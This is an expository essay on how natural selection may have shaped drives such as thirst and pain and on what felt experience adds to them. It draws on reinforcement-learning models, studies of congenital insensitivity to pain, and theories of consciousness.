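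The proof connects reward with the set point but not the set point with fitness, so an agent with a fatal set point would pursue it just as efficiently. Selection has to supply the second connection, and Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution adjusts the set points and the two exponents. They also accept that survival may be only a means to reproduction, and that parental sacrifice can override it. Their theory covers only rewards that depend on a regulated variable, which leaves out company and novelty, and it would need an extra term for sexual desire.

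### Searching for the best rewards

Singh and colleagues took an evolutionary approach to the problem. They fixed a measure of fitness and tested thousands of reward functions, which are rules that assign a reward to each state an agent can be in. They looked for the reward function that produced the fittest agents. The agents learned only from their rewards and had no access to their fitness scores.

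In the first experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Food was always available in one corner and water in another, but the corners differed from one agent's world to the next. Eating stopped the agent being hungry for a single step, and each such step added one point of fitness. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and an agent that had drunk had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at every step.

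The experimenters tested 3,240 reward functions that depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. Many outperformed the best function that copied fitness, with one value for being fed and another for being hungry. The best function overall gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every function that outperformed the best copy of fitness penalized thirst in this way.

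The size of the penalty mattered a great deal. Agents with too large a penalty stayed hydrated but ate too rarely, which lowered their fitness. The drive to drink was useful when it sent the agent to the water and then let it go back to the food.

Because a lifetime is limited, a reward that includes a penalty for thirst can serve fitness better than a reward for fitness itself. An agent rewarded only for eating could in principle work out that drinking makes eating possible, and given unlimited time the learning method in the experiment would find the best course of action. With the penalty, the agent values water from birth, which is useful in every world, and only has to learn what varies, such as where the water is. Real thirst plausibly has the same advantage over a general desire to leave descendants.

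A second experiment applied the same idea to play. Food was inside closed boxes and escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version there was no food for the first 10,000 steps, so nothing the agent did could raise its fitness then. The best of 54,000 reward functions still rewarded a hungry agent more for a half-opened box than for a closed one. Agents with this function spent the foodless half of their lives opening boxes, and were ready to eat as soon as food appeared. Curiosity in animals may have a similar origin. Singh and colleagues cite monkeys that press a bar for a chance to look out of a window, and hungry rats that explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating.

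These experiments show that selection could favour such rewards, but they don't simulate evolution itself. The experimenters defined fitness as food eaten, though they note that they could equally have counted offspring, and they ranked the reward functions by exhaustive search. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) simulates births and deaths instead of ranking reward functions by a chosen measure of fitness. Its agents inherit a reward function from a parent, learn during their lives, and reproduce or die depending on their age and energy. A reward function spreads only if the agents that carry it have more children, which is much closer to how selection acts on a real drive.

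### One currency or many

An animal with competing needs must have a way to compare them. One idea is that the brain converts every need into a common currency. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, that currency is drive. In the example, water was worth 1.06 and food 1.51, so the animal should eat.

Some physiological evidence supports this. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain are thought to signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got. Keramati and Gutkin point out that hormones reflecting the body's energy supply act on these neurons, with ghrelin stimulating them and leptin and insulin inhibiting them. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the same theory to salt, where the dopamine response depends on taste and on whether the animal is short of sodium. Because different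 needs can adjust this learning signal, it is at least a good candidate for a common currency.

Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* that needs can't be added up. Their group, led by the neuropsychologist Mark Solms, is building an artificial agent with three competing needs. They give the example of an animal in a burning building that scores 8 out of 10 for overheating and 8 out of 10 for suffocation. If these were amounts of the same thing, the animal would have a total need of 16 out of 20 and could lower it just by avoiding the flames, but it would then suffocate. They conclude that an organism has to monitor each need separately and treat the needs as different in kind.

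The example counts heavily against a plain sum. It has less force against Euclidean distance, because in that model air becomes more rewarding once the animal has cooled down and the competing need is gone. Fatal limits are still a problem. An animal with deficits of 6 and 8 has a drive of 10, and so does an animal with deficits of 0 and 10. If a deficit of 10 is fatal, the formula gives a living animal and a dead one the same score. Larger exponents help by making the worst deficit dominate. With both exponents at 10, deficits of 6 and 8 give a drive of 8.04, barely more than the larger deficit alone, but the formula still has no point at which a deficit becomes fatal.

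Solms and colleagues concede in a footnote that an organism must in the end use a single criterion to choose what to do. In their agent this is expected free energy, which is roughly how uncertain the agent is that it will stay within the states it needs to survive. They argue that the agent should calculate it from a model that keeps the needs separate. Both sides therefore agree that the final choice uses one scale, but disagree about how much information the brain discards before then. Keramati and Gutkin's agent also tracks each variable separately and combines them only to compute drive, so the gap is narrower than the burning building example suggests.

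Solms and colleagues also propose that feelings evolved different qualities because needs differ in kind. That is a further claim, since a car's dashboard also keeps fuel and temperature on separate dials without feeling anything.

### Balduzzi's measure of valence

Homeostatic reinforcement learning takes its set points as given. Balduzzi tries to do without them by measuring good and bad against the one state that is bad for any living system, which is no longer being able to respond.

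The measure uses a Jacobian, a table of sensitivities. Each entry gives how much one of the system's actions, including the firing of neurons, would change if one of its internal settings, such as the strength of a connection between neurons, changed slightly. The square root of the sum of the squared entries is the table's scale, which measures how responsive the system is overall. Balduzzi uses λ, the logarithm of this scale. When the system can no longer respond, as in death, the scale is zero and λ is minus infinity.

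Valence, on this account, is how fast λ is changing because of the body's internal signals, such as activity in pain receptors or a hormone that reflects the energy reserve:

valence = sum over signals of (effect of the signal on λ) × (rate at which the signal is changing)

A rise counts as good and a fall as bad, but only if the change affects the signals. This is why an anaesthetic can drastically reduce responsiveness without feeling terrible. In one of Balduzzi's simulations, a body ran down its energy reserve while the signal for that reserve was blocked, and its valence stayed at zero.

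The logarithm makes the same meal matter more to a depleted body. In the model, the energy reserve E scales all activity by the factor E/(E + E₀), where E₀ is a constant, set to 1 here. A meal that raises the reserve from 0.5 to 1 raises the factor from 0.33 to 0.5, and λ by about 0.41. The same meal at a reserve of 4 raises λ by only 0.02. A loss also changes λ more than an equal gain. From a reserve of 1, losing half a unit lowers λ by 0.41, while gaining half a unit raises it by 0.18.

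Balduzzi also let the simulated body learn how strongly to respond to injury. When it learned to protect its energy and tissue, it rested after an injury, and injuries that were harder to repair produced more negative valence. When it learned to maximize λ itself, it became more active after an injury. Its valence was strongly positive at first, but then its reserve collapsed. A body that pursued good feelings directly would therefore soon endanger itself, and Balduzzi concludes that learning or selection has to keep feelings in line with what the body needs.

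Two features of the account are hard to reconcile with real animals. It measures distance from something like death, so it tracks survival rather than gene transmission and doesn't explain why mating or raising young would feel good. It also treats valence as a rate of change, so a steady signal shouldn't be felt. Balduzzi accepts that pain that persisted under constant signals would count against the hypothesis, but suggests that nerves keep becoming more sensitive during strong, lasting pain. The parabrachial neurons that fire steadily during lasting pain in mice could be a counterexample, if their activity encodes the pain.

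### What the equations leave out

None of this mathematics refers to experience. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, "drive" is a distance and "reward" is a difference between two distances. Singh and colleagues' reward functions are lists of numbers. Balduzzi connects the mathematics to feeling through a separate hypothesis, that changes in λ due to internal signals are felt as good or bad. This hypothesis builds on a companion paper, *Differential Functionalism* (Balduzzi, 2026), which proposes that Jacobians shape the structure of experience. The paper presents this as a principle of parallelism, meaning that physical structure and experience vary together. Such a principle could be correct and well tested without explaining why they vary together.

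The equations don't even determine which rewards would be unpleasant. In the grid world with food and water, the best reward function gave hungry agents negative numbers. Adding 1 to every reward would make all of them positive. If the agents' initial expectations were raised to match, they would learn and behave in exactly the same way. The agent is guided by whether one state scores higher than another, so the zero point is arbitrary. The line between pain and pleasure doesn't seem arbitrary, since choosing the less painful of two injuries is obviously different from choosing the tastier of two meals.

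Researchers who work with such models also disagree about whether their simulations feel anything. Solms and colleagues think an artificial agent that regulates its own needs under uncertainty may plausibly be said to feel. Balduzzi holds that the computer running his model has no valence, because it draws its power from outside and does nothing to sustain itself. They disagree about what else a system needs before it feels its drives, and no one can settle this from either group's equations.

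Selection has the same limitation. Fitch and colleagues observe that it acts only on outward effects, so it cannot act on inner contents that have none. If the unpleasantness of thirst helps an animal find water, it must already be part of the process these models describe, perhaps as the drive itself or as the signal that teaches the animal what to avoid.

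## Where feeling and fitness come apart

If selection ties drives to proxies for fitness, feeling should match fitness where those proxies served an animal's ancestors well, and diverge from it elsewhere. Pain is the best test of how much this match matters, because a few people are born unable to feel it.

### Life without pain

About one person in a million has congenital insensitivity to pain, according to GeneReviews' *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview*, which bases the estimate on fewer than 30 known cases in the UK. *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) traced one form to a single gene. The research began with a boy in northern Pakistan who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals in street performances. He died at about 14 after jumping off a roof, before the researchers could examine him.

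They then studied six children, aged 4 to 14, from three families in the same region. None had ever felt pain. All had bitten and injured their lips or tongue in their first four years, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had had fractures or bone infections, which doctors found only after the child limped or stopped using a limb. The children could feel touch, pressure and tickling, and could tell hot food from cold. When a doctor squeezed their Achilles tendons, they felt the squeeze but didn't find it unpleasant. The older children had learned what was supposed to hurt, and acted as if in pain after football tackles.

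Each family had a different mutation in SCN9A, a gene for a channel that lets sodium into nociceptors and so helps them fire. The researchers put the normal gene into cultured cells and measured a strong sodium current. With any of the three mutated versions, the current was no greater than background.

Drissi, Woods and Woods (2020), in *Understanding the genetic basis of congenital insensitivity to pain*, report that children born unable to feel pain pick up habits such as saying "ow" in their first decade but don't learn to avoid injury. Broken bones can heal if the child rests them, but repeated unnoticed injuries destroy the joints, often by the age of ten. Boys in particular tend not to learn what is dangerous, and some die doing things that pain would have stopped them from doing. Affected women tend to be cautious, which suggests that deliberate care can partly make up for the lack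 of pain.

There is much less evidence about early death than about injury. Cox and colleagues knew of no increase in early deaths in their three families, despite the first boy's death, and MedlinePlus' *Congenital insensitivity to pain* says only that life expectancy may be shorter. Lischka, Eggermann and colleagues (2023) point out in *Genetic landscape of congenital insensitivity to pain* that most knowledge of these disorders comes from single cases and small groups. Mice that lack the SCN9A channel throughout the body die soon after birth because they fail to feed. Newborn mice find milk by smell, which also depends on the channel, so their deaths provide little evidence about pain.

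Better figures exist for a related disorder in which people can neither feel pain nor sweat. It results from mutations in NTRK1, the gene for a receptor that nociceptors need in order to develop. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical and genetic characteristics of three patients with congenital insensitivity to pain*, reviewed 178 published cases. Of these patients, 75% had injured themselves, for instance by biting their fingers, and 63% had fractures or deformed joints. If a case report didn't mention a symptom, the review counted it as absent, so the true rates may be higher.

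The largest single group of patients is at a hospital in southern Israel. Klaitman, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *Living without pain*, found 1,459 episodes of infection, mostly in the legs and feet, among 63 patients there between January 2014 and January 2023, or about 23 per patient. Nine died during those years, and the oldest in the group was 33. According to *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis*, a case report from 2026, nearly 20% of children with the condition once died before the age of three, but earlier diagnosis and closer care have considerably improved their chances.

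Painlessness can't explain all of these deaths. People who don't sweat can die of overheating, and the faulty receptor also weakens their defences against a common bacterium, *Staphylococcus aureus*. Two of the nine Israeli patients died of cardiac arrest after surgery, probably because the nerves that regulate the heart were faulty too.

The SCN9A form of pain insensitivity is a better test of what losing pain alone does. Human Disease Genes' *Clinical Characteristics* describes patients with normal intelligence and normal automatic functions, whose only other deficit is the loss of smell. They still suffer frequent burns, cuts and fractures. It is therefore well established that people without working nociceptors get badly hurt, but only probable that they die younger. The harm would presumably have been greater for ancestors who had no surgeons or antibiotics.

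### Dangers that people can't feel

People with normal pain also get no warning of dangers that their bodies don't detect. Drissi and colleagues note that nociceptors respond to almost every kind of tissue damage except damage from ionising radiation. In 1987, scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took apart a radiotherapy machine from an abandoned clinic. The caesium inside glowed blue. People carried pieces home and rubbed the powder on their skin, and four of them died.

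Natural radiation is weak almost everywhere, so an ancestor who could sense it would seldom have gained anything by moving away. Selection therefore had little opportunity to favor that ability.

Lack of oxygen is a less obvious case, because the carotid bodies detect it and make a person breathe harder. But the extra breathing also keeps carbon dioxide low, and carbon dioxide is the main cause of the urge to breathe. A person on a high mountain or in an unpressurized aircraft can therefore become dangerously short of oxygen without feeling suffocated. Climbers pant and get headaches, but they feel much less desperate than someone with a blocked airway.

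In 1875 the balloon *Zénith* carried three Frenchmen above 8,000 metres, and two of them died. They had brought oxygen but became too weak to reach for it. The survivor, Gaston Tissandier, remembered feeling a kind of inner joy and no suffering as his mind and body failed.

Swimmers can cause the same mismatch at sea level. Breathing rapidly before a dive lowers the carbon dioxide in their blood but adds little oxygen, because the blood is already almost saturated. The urge to breathe then comes late, and some swimmers faint underwater before they feel it.

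### Rewards that no longer fit

Other proxies work as they did for our ancestors, but no longer help because our surroundings have changed. Sweetness was a good sign of energy when the sweetest foods were ripe fruit and honey and both were hard to get, but it is a poor guide to what to eat in a supermarket. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, a misleading taste draws an animal away from its set point. Artificial sweeteners are an extreme example, since they taste sweet but provide almost no energy.

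The World Health Organization estimated that 16% of the world's adults had obesity in 2022. Sweetness is only one of many causes, including portion sizes, inactivity and inherited differences. Still, human appetite has changed very little since food became plentiful, whereas an appetite that tracked fitness directly would have changed.

Drugs bypass the senses. Heroin acts on the same receptors as the body's own painkilling substances, while cocaine slows the removal of dopamine, which carries a learning signal about reward. Sugar at least delivers some of the energy its taste predicts, whereas cocaine produces a signal of benefit without any benefit, and the user still learns to seek the drug. Drunkenness, which James gave as an exception to his law, is another example.

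### Signals that last too long or fade too soon

Doctors usually call pain chronic when it has lasted more than three months. In the US National Health Interview Survey for 2023, 24.3% of adults reported pain on most days or every day over the previous three months, and 8.5% had pain that often limited their life or work.

Some of this pain is still useful. Arthritis pain, for example, may discourage a person from overloading a joint that is still deteriorating. But pain can continue after an injury has healed, or come from a damaged nerve that fires without any stimulus. The survey figure includes both kinds of pain, so it sets an upper limit on how common useless chronic pain is.

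Pain that persists after an injury can help a wounded animal survive. Nociceptors and neurons in the spinal cord become more sensitive, so that even a light touch hurts and the animal protects the wound. In 2014 Robyn Crook and colleagues tested whether this sensitization helps squid survive by cutting the tip off one arm of some squid and then putting them in a tank with predatory fish. The fish pursued injured squid more readily than healthy ones, and the injured squid began defending themselves earlier. Other squid were given an anaesthetic during the injury, which prevented the sensitization, and fewer of them survived than of those injured without it.

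Thirst tends to fail in the opposite way, by weakening with age. In an experiment published in 1984 by Paddy Phillips and colleagues, seven healthy men aged 67 to 75 and seven aged 20 to 31 went without water for 24 hours. The older men's blood became more concentrated, yet they reported less thirst and drank less when allowed to. Their kidneys also conserved water less well, even though they had more vasopressin in their blood.

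Natural selection acts more weakly on traits that appear late in life. A mutation that weakened thirst at 20 could have left an ancestor with few or no children, while one that weakened it at 75 would have affected only the few people who lived that long, most of whom had finished having children. Selection doesn't stop entirely at that age, because grandparents can still help their families, but it is probably too weak to keep every part of the thirst system working well.

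### Why false alarms can be worth having

A feeling can also be usually wrong and still be good for the animal. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) compares defences such as pain, vomiting and anxiety to smoke detectors. People put up with smoke detectors even though most alarms come from burnt toast, because a false alarm does little harm and a missed fire is catastrophic.

Suppose that a noise in the grass might be a predator. Fleeing costs 10 units of energy, and failing to flee from a real predator costs 1,000. If fleeing gives complete protection, the animal should flee whenever

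probability of danger > cost of responding ÷ cost of the danger = 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1%

| Chance of a predator | Average cost of staying | Cost of fleeing | False alarms per 100 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 10 | 99.5 |
| 1% | 10 | 10 | 99 |
| 5% | 50 | 10 | 95 |
| 20% | 200 | 10 | 80 |

At the 1% threshold, fleeing and staying carry the same expected loss, and 99 of every 100 flights are from nothing. An animal that flees from every noise above the threshold will have a lower overall share of false alarms, because some of those noises are much more likely to be lions. Nesse's conclusion that 99% of responses will be false alarms is therefore true only of noises exactly at the threshold. His example gives the same 1% threshold, since escaping uses 100 calories and an animal that stays when there is a lion would lose 10,000.

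The threshold also depends on how well the response works. If fleeing prevents only half of the expected harm, the threshold should be 2% rather than 1%, because the animal gives up just as much by fleeing but gets half the benefit. An animal that can tell a lion's footsteps from the wind can ignore more harmless noises without running a greater risk.

Much ordinary pain fits this reasoning. Nociceptors respond to pressure or heat that would cause damage if it continued, so pain often starts before tissue is harmed. The principle also explains why painkillers are usually safe, since any one dose probably blocks an unnecessary warning. Nesse adds that blocking a defence is occasionally disastrous, as when a patient who takes too much cough medicine after surgery develops pneumonia. People with congenital insensitivity to pain get none of these warnings, including the few they need.

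False alarms of this kind are useful if the rule that produces them leaves an animal better off over many occasions, however many single alarms are wasted. This distinguishes them from malfunctions, which leave the animal worse off overall. Some mutations in the SCN9A gene, for example, make its channel overactive instead of disabling it. *Co‐Occurrence of SCN9A and PRRT2 Variants in a Patient* (2026) describes one of the resulting disorders, primary erythromelalgia, in which warmth or exercise sets off burning pain, usually in the feet. Cox and colleagues explain that these mutations change the threshold at which the channel opens, which makes the neurons too excitable. Mild warmth is not a one-in-a-hundred sign of a serious burn, so the pain has no benefit to offset its harm.

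Excess pain can be useful at first but become a malfunction if it lasts, because the harm it does adds up. If guarding a sore back does 10 units of harm a day, it does 1,000 units in 100 days. If it can prevent at most one injury that would do 1,000 units of harm, then guarding for more than 100 days does more harm than it prevents, even if the injury would otherwise be certain.

In real cases nobody knows precisely how large these harms are, which is a weakness of the principle. Someone who assumes a large enough catastrophe can make any amount of anxiety or pain look sensible. The squid experiment is more convincing because it measured what happened to animals without the defence.

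### What the mismatches support

Feelings track fitness only imperfectly, which fits the view that selection shaped drives around proxies for fitness that worked for our ancestors. Radiation can harm people without hurting them, and sweetness keeps its appeal even when food is plentiful. Yet burns hurt, whereas they would be as likely to feel pleasant as painful if feelings had no connection with fitness.

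This explanation is easy to give after the fact, since a biologist can usually find some ancestral condition to match a known mismatch. Comparing species is a better test, because animals with different ancestral conditions should have different proxies. Naked mole-rats live in crowded burrows where carbon dioxide builds up and makes their tissues acidic. Acid is a sign of injury in most mammals, but in mole-rats it would be a constant false alarm. Their nociceptors don't fire in response to acid, and in 2011 Ewan Smith and colleagues traced this to a change in the same sodium channel that Cox and colleagues had studied. Cats eat almost nothing but meat, so sweetness is no longer a useful proxy for them, and their gene for part of the sweetness receptor no longer works.

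This is good evidence about drives and the nerves that produce them. It doesn't show that selection favoured the feelings, because unfelt processes have the same kinds of mismatch. The older men's kidneys conserved water poorly at the same time as their thirst was failing. Inflammation, which Nesse lists among the defences that go off too readily, can do so in tissue where a person feels nothing.

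The injuries of children with congenital insensitivity to pain show that the pain system as a whole protects the body, but they don't show how much the feeling itself contributes either. According to GeneReviews, every known cause of the condition either stops nociceptors from working or prevents them from developing. An affected child's brain therefore receives no danger signal from a burn, and the child lacks both the pain and the neural activity that normally accompanies it.

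In *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, Newen and Montemayor (2025) consider whether consciousness is an adaptation, an inseparable part of something else that is an adaptation, or a useless by-product (epiphenomenalism). They reject epiphenomenalism because they find the objections to it convincing, and they argue that felt pain brings advantages of its own, though they accept that survival reactions can in principle occur without consciousness. All three possibilities predict the mismatches described here. Whichever is true, radiation is painless because nociceptors don't respond to it, and sugar stays pleasant because the brain still treats sweetness as a sign of energy.

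To tell the feeling apart from the danger signal, researchers would need cases in which the signal still reaches the brain but the feeling is missing or altered. Pain asymbolia, in which people with brain damage say they feel pain but don't mind it, is closer to such a case than congenital insensitivity to pain is.

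## What feeling might add to an unfelt drive

Children with congenital insensitivity to pain lack the danger signal as well as the feeling, so we can't tell from their injuries what the feeling itself is for. Many researchers think it has a function, and they have proposed several. The philosopher Jerry Fodor was sceptical. In *Phenomenal consciousness* (2025), the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey quotes Fodor's remark that consciousness seems to be "among the chronically unemployed", since as far as anyone knows our minds could do everything just as well without it.

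To answer Fodor's remark, a proposal has to explain what feeling adds to an unfelt drive. Such a drive could be far more flexible than a reflex. It could last as long as the need does, compete with other drives and affect what the animal learns. Most proposals instead compare feeling with a reflex, and feeling easily seems more useful because a reflex does only one thing.

### Taking over the whole animal

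Derek Denton, an Australian physiologist who studied thirst and salt appetite, called feelings such as hunger, thirst and breathlessness primordial emotions. Newen and Montemayor report that he described them as "imperious sensations" that take over the whole stream of consciousness and compel an intention to act. On this view, the function of thirst is to make finding water the animal's main priority until it has drunk.

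A reflex can shut an eye or pull back a paw, but it can't get a sheep across a dry plain to a waterhole. To make that trip, the sheep has to stop grazing and use its legs, eyes and memory together for hours.

There is good evidence that thirst takes over in this way. In 1999 Denton and colleagues made ten men thirsty with infusions of salt water and scanned their brains. Activity in the cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the brain's two halves, correlated with the men's ratings of their thirst, and some of it disappeared as soon as they had drunk their fill. In 2019 William Allen and colleagues recorded about 24,000 neurons in 34 regions of the mouse brain. In thirsty mice, a signal that water was coming set off activity that quickly spread across the brain. When the team stimulated the thirst neurons of mice that had drunk enough, the pattern of activity seen in thirsty mice returned.

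The mouse recordings also suggest that the takeover may not require feeling, because a small group of neurons with the right connections can change activity almost everywhere in the brain, much as an emergency signal in a computer suspends every other task. The most direct evidence against Denton's proposal would be a person who searched for water as urgently as a thirsty person while sincerely reporting no thirst.

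People can also resist a primordial emotion for a while. Newen and Montemayor give the example of someone carrying a very hot plate, who may put up with the pain because they could burn other people or lose their job if they dropped it. The pain interrupts what the person was doing, but they can still choose how to respond.

Damasio and Damasio put this kind of choice at the centre of their account. They think feelings inform an organism about the state of its own body. Bacteria and plants keep themselves alive by sensing and responding, but nothing in them represents what has gone wrong, so Damasio and Damasio call their regulation covert. Hunger is overt because it represents the body as short of food and suggests what to do about it, which lets the animal regulate its life by deliberating. A reflex can't do this, because it moves a limb without making the reason available to the rest of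 the brain.

Lundh (2025), in *Feeling and Knowing. Making Minds Conscious*, reviews Antonio Damasio's book-length account of this history. Lundh points out that feelings don't seem to be mistaken in the way perceptions can be, because to feel tired is to be tired. That may be true of tiredness, but a feeling can still mislead an animal about its body. Thirst, for example, fades before the water an animal drinks has reached its blood.

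A person can also have the information without the feeling. Someone with diabetes can read their blood sugar on a monitor and eat before they feel unwell. The reading gives them accurate, overt knowledge of the inside of their body and a good basis for deliberation, but it isn't hunger. A defender of Damasio could answer that the reading would not lead anyone to eat unless they dreaded the effects of low blood sugar. Feeling would then have a different role, which is to make the information matter to the person.

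### What pain adds to pulling away

The withdrawal reflex starts to pull a hand off a hot stove before the pain arrives. Newen and Montemayor therefore ask what the pain adds, and they claim that it has four advantages.

1. The hand goes on hurting, so the person keeps it away from the stove.
2. The person looks after the hand for as long as it hurts, by not leaning on it or gripping things, and this helps it heal.
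3. Pain is a general sign of harm. It covers a great variety of injuries, including ones from dangers that are new to the animal, while an unconscious trigger responds to a limited range of cues.
4. One painful experience can be enough to learn from, whereas unconscious associative learning typically takes many repetitions.

These advantages belong to what their ALARM theory calls basic arousal, the most primitive form of consciousness. The theory starts from homeostasis, which usually works by slow adjustment, as when an animal sweats more as the day gets warmer. If the temperature suddenly becomes intolerable, slow adjustment is useless, and the animal needs a process that gives the extreme signal full weight and triggers an immediate response, usually flight. A later form of consciousness, general alertness, adds the ability to direct attention, which lets someone keep hold of the hot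 plate.

Newen and Montemayor argue that basic arousal doesn't depend on the cortex. Children born with almost no cortex seem to show comfort and distress. Cats without a cortex move about purposefully and can learn to distinguish two visual cues in a maze. When experimenters stimulated part of the thalamus in anaesthetized macaques, the monkeys woke up and reacted to painful stimuli, but weren't alert enough for tasks that needed focused attention. The effects of the anaesthetic returned as soon as the stimulation stopped.

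Animals that have lost more of the brain behave very differently. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a review of research on pain in fish, quotes an older report on decerebrate rats, whose brainstem and spinal cord work without the forebrain. The rats reacted to a noxious stimulus, then went straight back to grooming. They didn't keep licking the injury or avoid the experimenter. This supports the idea that caring for a wound and avoiding its cause need parts of the brain that withdrawal doesn't. It doesn't show that these behaviors need feeling, because the rats had also lost the forebrain's unfelt processing.

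The same difficulty affects all four advantages. An unfelt danger signal that lasted would keep the hand away from the stove and protect it while it healed. The signal would be general if many kinds of injury produced it, and an animal would learn from one experience if the signal changed connections between neurons strongly enough. The fourth advantage is the easiest to test and already looks doubtful, since rats can learn to avoid a new flavour after one bout of sickness, even if they are anaesthetised throughout it.

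Newen and Montemayor allow that an alarm can work without being felt. They claim that survival reactions began as unconscious processes, later became connected with felt pain, and then brought new advantages. Showing this would require evidence that the advantages came from the feeling, rather than from the longer-lasting and better-connected signals that presumably evolved at the same time.

### Choosing when inherited responses fail

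An animal that is short of air breathes harder, and this nearly always works. It fails in a burning building, where each extra breath brings in more bad air. Solms and colleagues use this case to explain what they think feeling is for. Without further guidance, the trapped animals would behave more or less at random, and only those that happened to get out would survive. The survivors' offspring might inherit the useful tendency, but this would come too late for the animals that died.

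If an animal feels suffocation, the feeling eases or worsens as the animal moves, so it can tell whether its actions are working while there is still time to try something else. Solms and colleagues think that feeling evolved because it makes this kind of choice possible, and that it has existed for at least 550 million years.

According to Solms and colleagues, people feel the needs that call for voluntary action and that they are uncertain about meeting, while the body deals with the rest automatically. For example, a full bladder may go unnoticed through a long lecture and become pressing at the end, when the person can do something about it. If the need becomes acute, it intrudes during the lecture anyway.

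Climbers who are short of oxygen don't feel suffocated, and they don't hurry down as they would hurry out of a smoky room. This fits well with the idea that feeling adds something to a drive, but it isn't a clean test. The climbers lack the carbon dioxide signal as well as the feeling, and either could explain why they stay.

A more serious objection is that feedback on an action doesn't have to be felt. The gut bacterium *E. coli* changes direction less often while the concentration of food is rising, which keeps it moving towards more food. It registers whether its present course is working, but few people think it feels anything. Solms and colleagues can reply that the bacterium doesn't decide which of several needs to put first or revise its confidence in a plan. This reply makes priorities and uncertainty essential to their theory, and they are trying to build both into a machine.

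### An artificial agent with three needs

The agent is a computer program that has to meet three competing needs to stay "alive". A separate part of the simulation keeps track of the agent's body and surroundings, which the agent cannot access directly. At each step, the agent receives a limited set of observations and sends back an action. It uses the observations to estimate the state of its needs, decides which to put first, chooses a plan, and revises its confidence in the plan as results come in. Solms and colleagues call the boundary between the agent and everything else a Markov blanket, a term from statistics for a set of variables through which all influence between two parts of a system passes.

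Hedonic place preference is a test of feeling that does not rely on speech. Experts ranked it first in an informal poll at a 2024 conference on nonhuman consciousness in Kathmandu. Instinct and simple learning can explain why an animal spends more time in a place where it found food. It is more surprising that zebrafish keep returning to a place where they received cocaine, because the drug meets none of their inherited needs. The natural explanation is that they like how it makes them feel.

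Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would pass the test, but they don't report having run it. Experimenters would place signals that used to appear when a need was met at a location that no longer meets it. Solms and colleagues expect the agent to infer that it could reduce the need there, put that need first, and go. It would then wrongly conclude that its condition was improving, and would keep returning until the need grew too large for the misleading signals to hide.

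Even a successful trial would not convince Solms and colleagues that the agent felt anything, and they imagine two cases to show why. An unfeeling agent that knew its own nutrition perfectly would fail the test, because it would notice at once that the place provided no nutrition. If a faulty sensor registered cocaine as food, however, an unfeeling agent would pass and soon run out of fuel. Solms and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge the mechanism instead of the behaviour. They think an agent with the mechanism they describe "may plausibly be said to feel something", and that gently pushing it away from its preferred state would be as good a test as the elaborate trial.

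Misleading signals fool both the agent built by Solms and colleagues and the one with the faulty sensor, so the argument depends heavily on the difference between them. Solms and colleagues say the difference is felt uncertainty. In the program, however, uncertainty is the spread of a probability distribution, which a weather forecast also has. The agent's uncertainty does differ from a forecast's, because it concerns the agent's own survival and guides its behavior. Whether this would make the uncertainty felt depends on whether a function can explain an experience, which no place preference test can settle.

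### Weighing one need against another

Fixed responses also become impractical when an animal has many needs. If it has five needs, each with ten possible levels of urgency, there are 100,000 possible combinations, too many for it to inherit a separate response to each. If the brain converts every level of every need into a value on one scale, it requires only 50 values, and it can serve whichever need scores highest.

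Cabanac, who discovered alliesthesia, proposed that pleasure is this scale. *The value of consciousness* (Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues, 2025) cites rats that put up with cold to reach tastier food. Cold and taste have nothing in common physically, but an animal can compare them by how pleasant or unpleasant they are.

Simon Brown and Jonathan Birch developed the idea in a 2025 paper, which Fitch and colleagues summarize. Brown and Birch don't treat every trade-off as a sign of feeling. Bacteria balance attractive chemicals against harmful ones, but natural selection could have set that balance directly. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, will cross a harmful barrier to reach the smell of food, more readily when it is hungry, but Brown and Birch consider its trade-offs too inflexible to require consciousness. Hermit crabs, by contrast, take many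 things into account when they decide whether to keep a shell, move to an empty one or fight another crab for its shell.

In 2009 Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs were more likely to abandon the kinds of shell they disliked than the kinds they preferred. A pure reflex would have driven them out of either kind at the same strength of shock, so the crabs were weighing the shock against the quality of the shell.

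A stricter test would give an animal two options it had never had to compare, such as a familiar discomfort and a newly learned reward. If it chose sensibly from the start, that would suggest it values both on one scale. If the worm passed, Brown and Birch would have to conclude either that it feels or that this sort of flexibility doesn't require feeling.

But a single scale need not be a feeling, as Keramati and Gutkin's measure of drive shows. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, a review from October 2026, makes the same point about Cabanac's idea of a common currency, which can explain how animals choose between different goods without showing that every such choice involves conscious pleasure.

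The philosopher Walter Veit uses the common currency in a more ambitious theory of when consciousness began. Veit uses the term "pathological complexity" for how hard it is for an animal to divide its time and energy between feeding, growing, escaping predators and breeding over its life. This problem became much harder in the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago, as animals evolved bodies that could do many more things. Veit proposes that valence evolved in response, as a running estimate of what each possible action was worth.

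*On the evolution, science, and metaphysics of consciousness* (Veit, 2025) is a reply to de Weerd, who agrees that consciousness research has neglected evolution but rejects the more radical change of method that Veit wants. It is also hard to tell where Veit's thesis draws the line between organisms that feel and those that don't. An oak has to divide its resources between growth, defence and acorns, so facing trade-offs can't be enough. Veit needs the trade-offs to pass some threshold of complexity, and there is no agreed way to measure that complexity.

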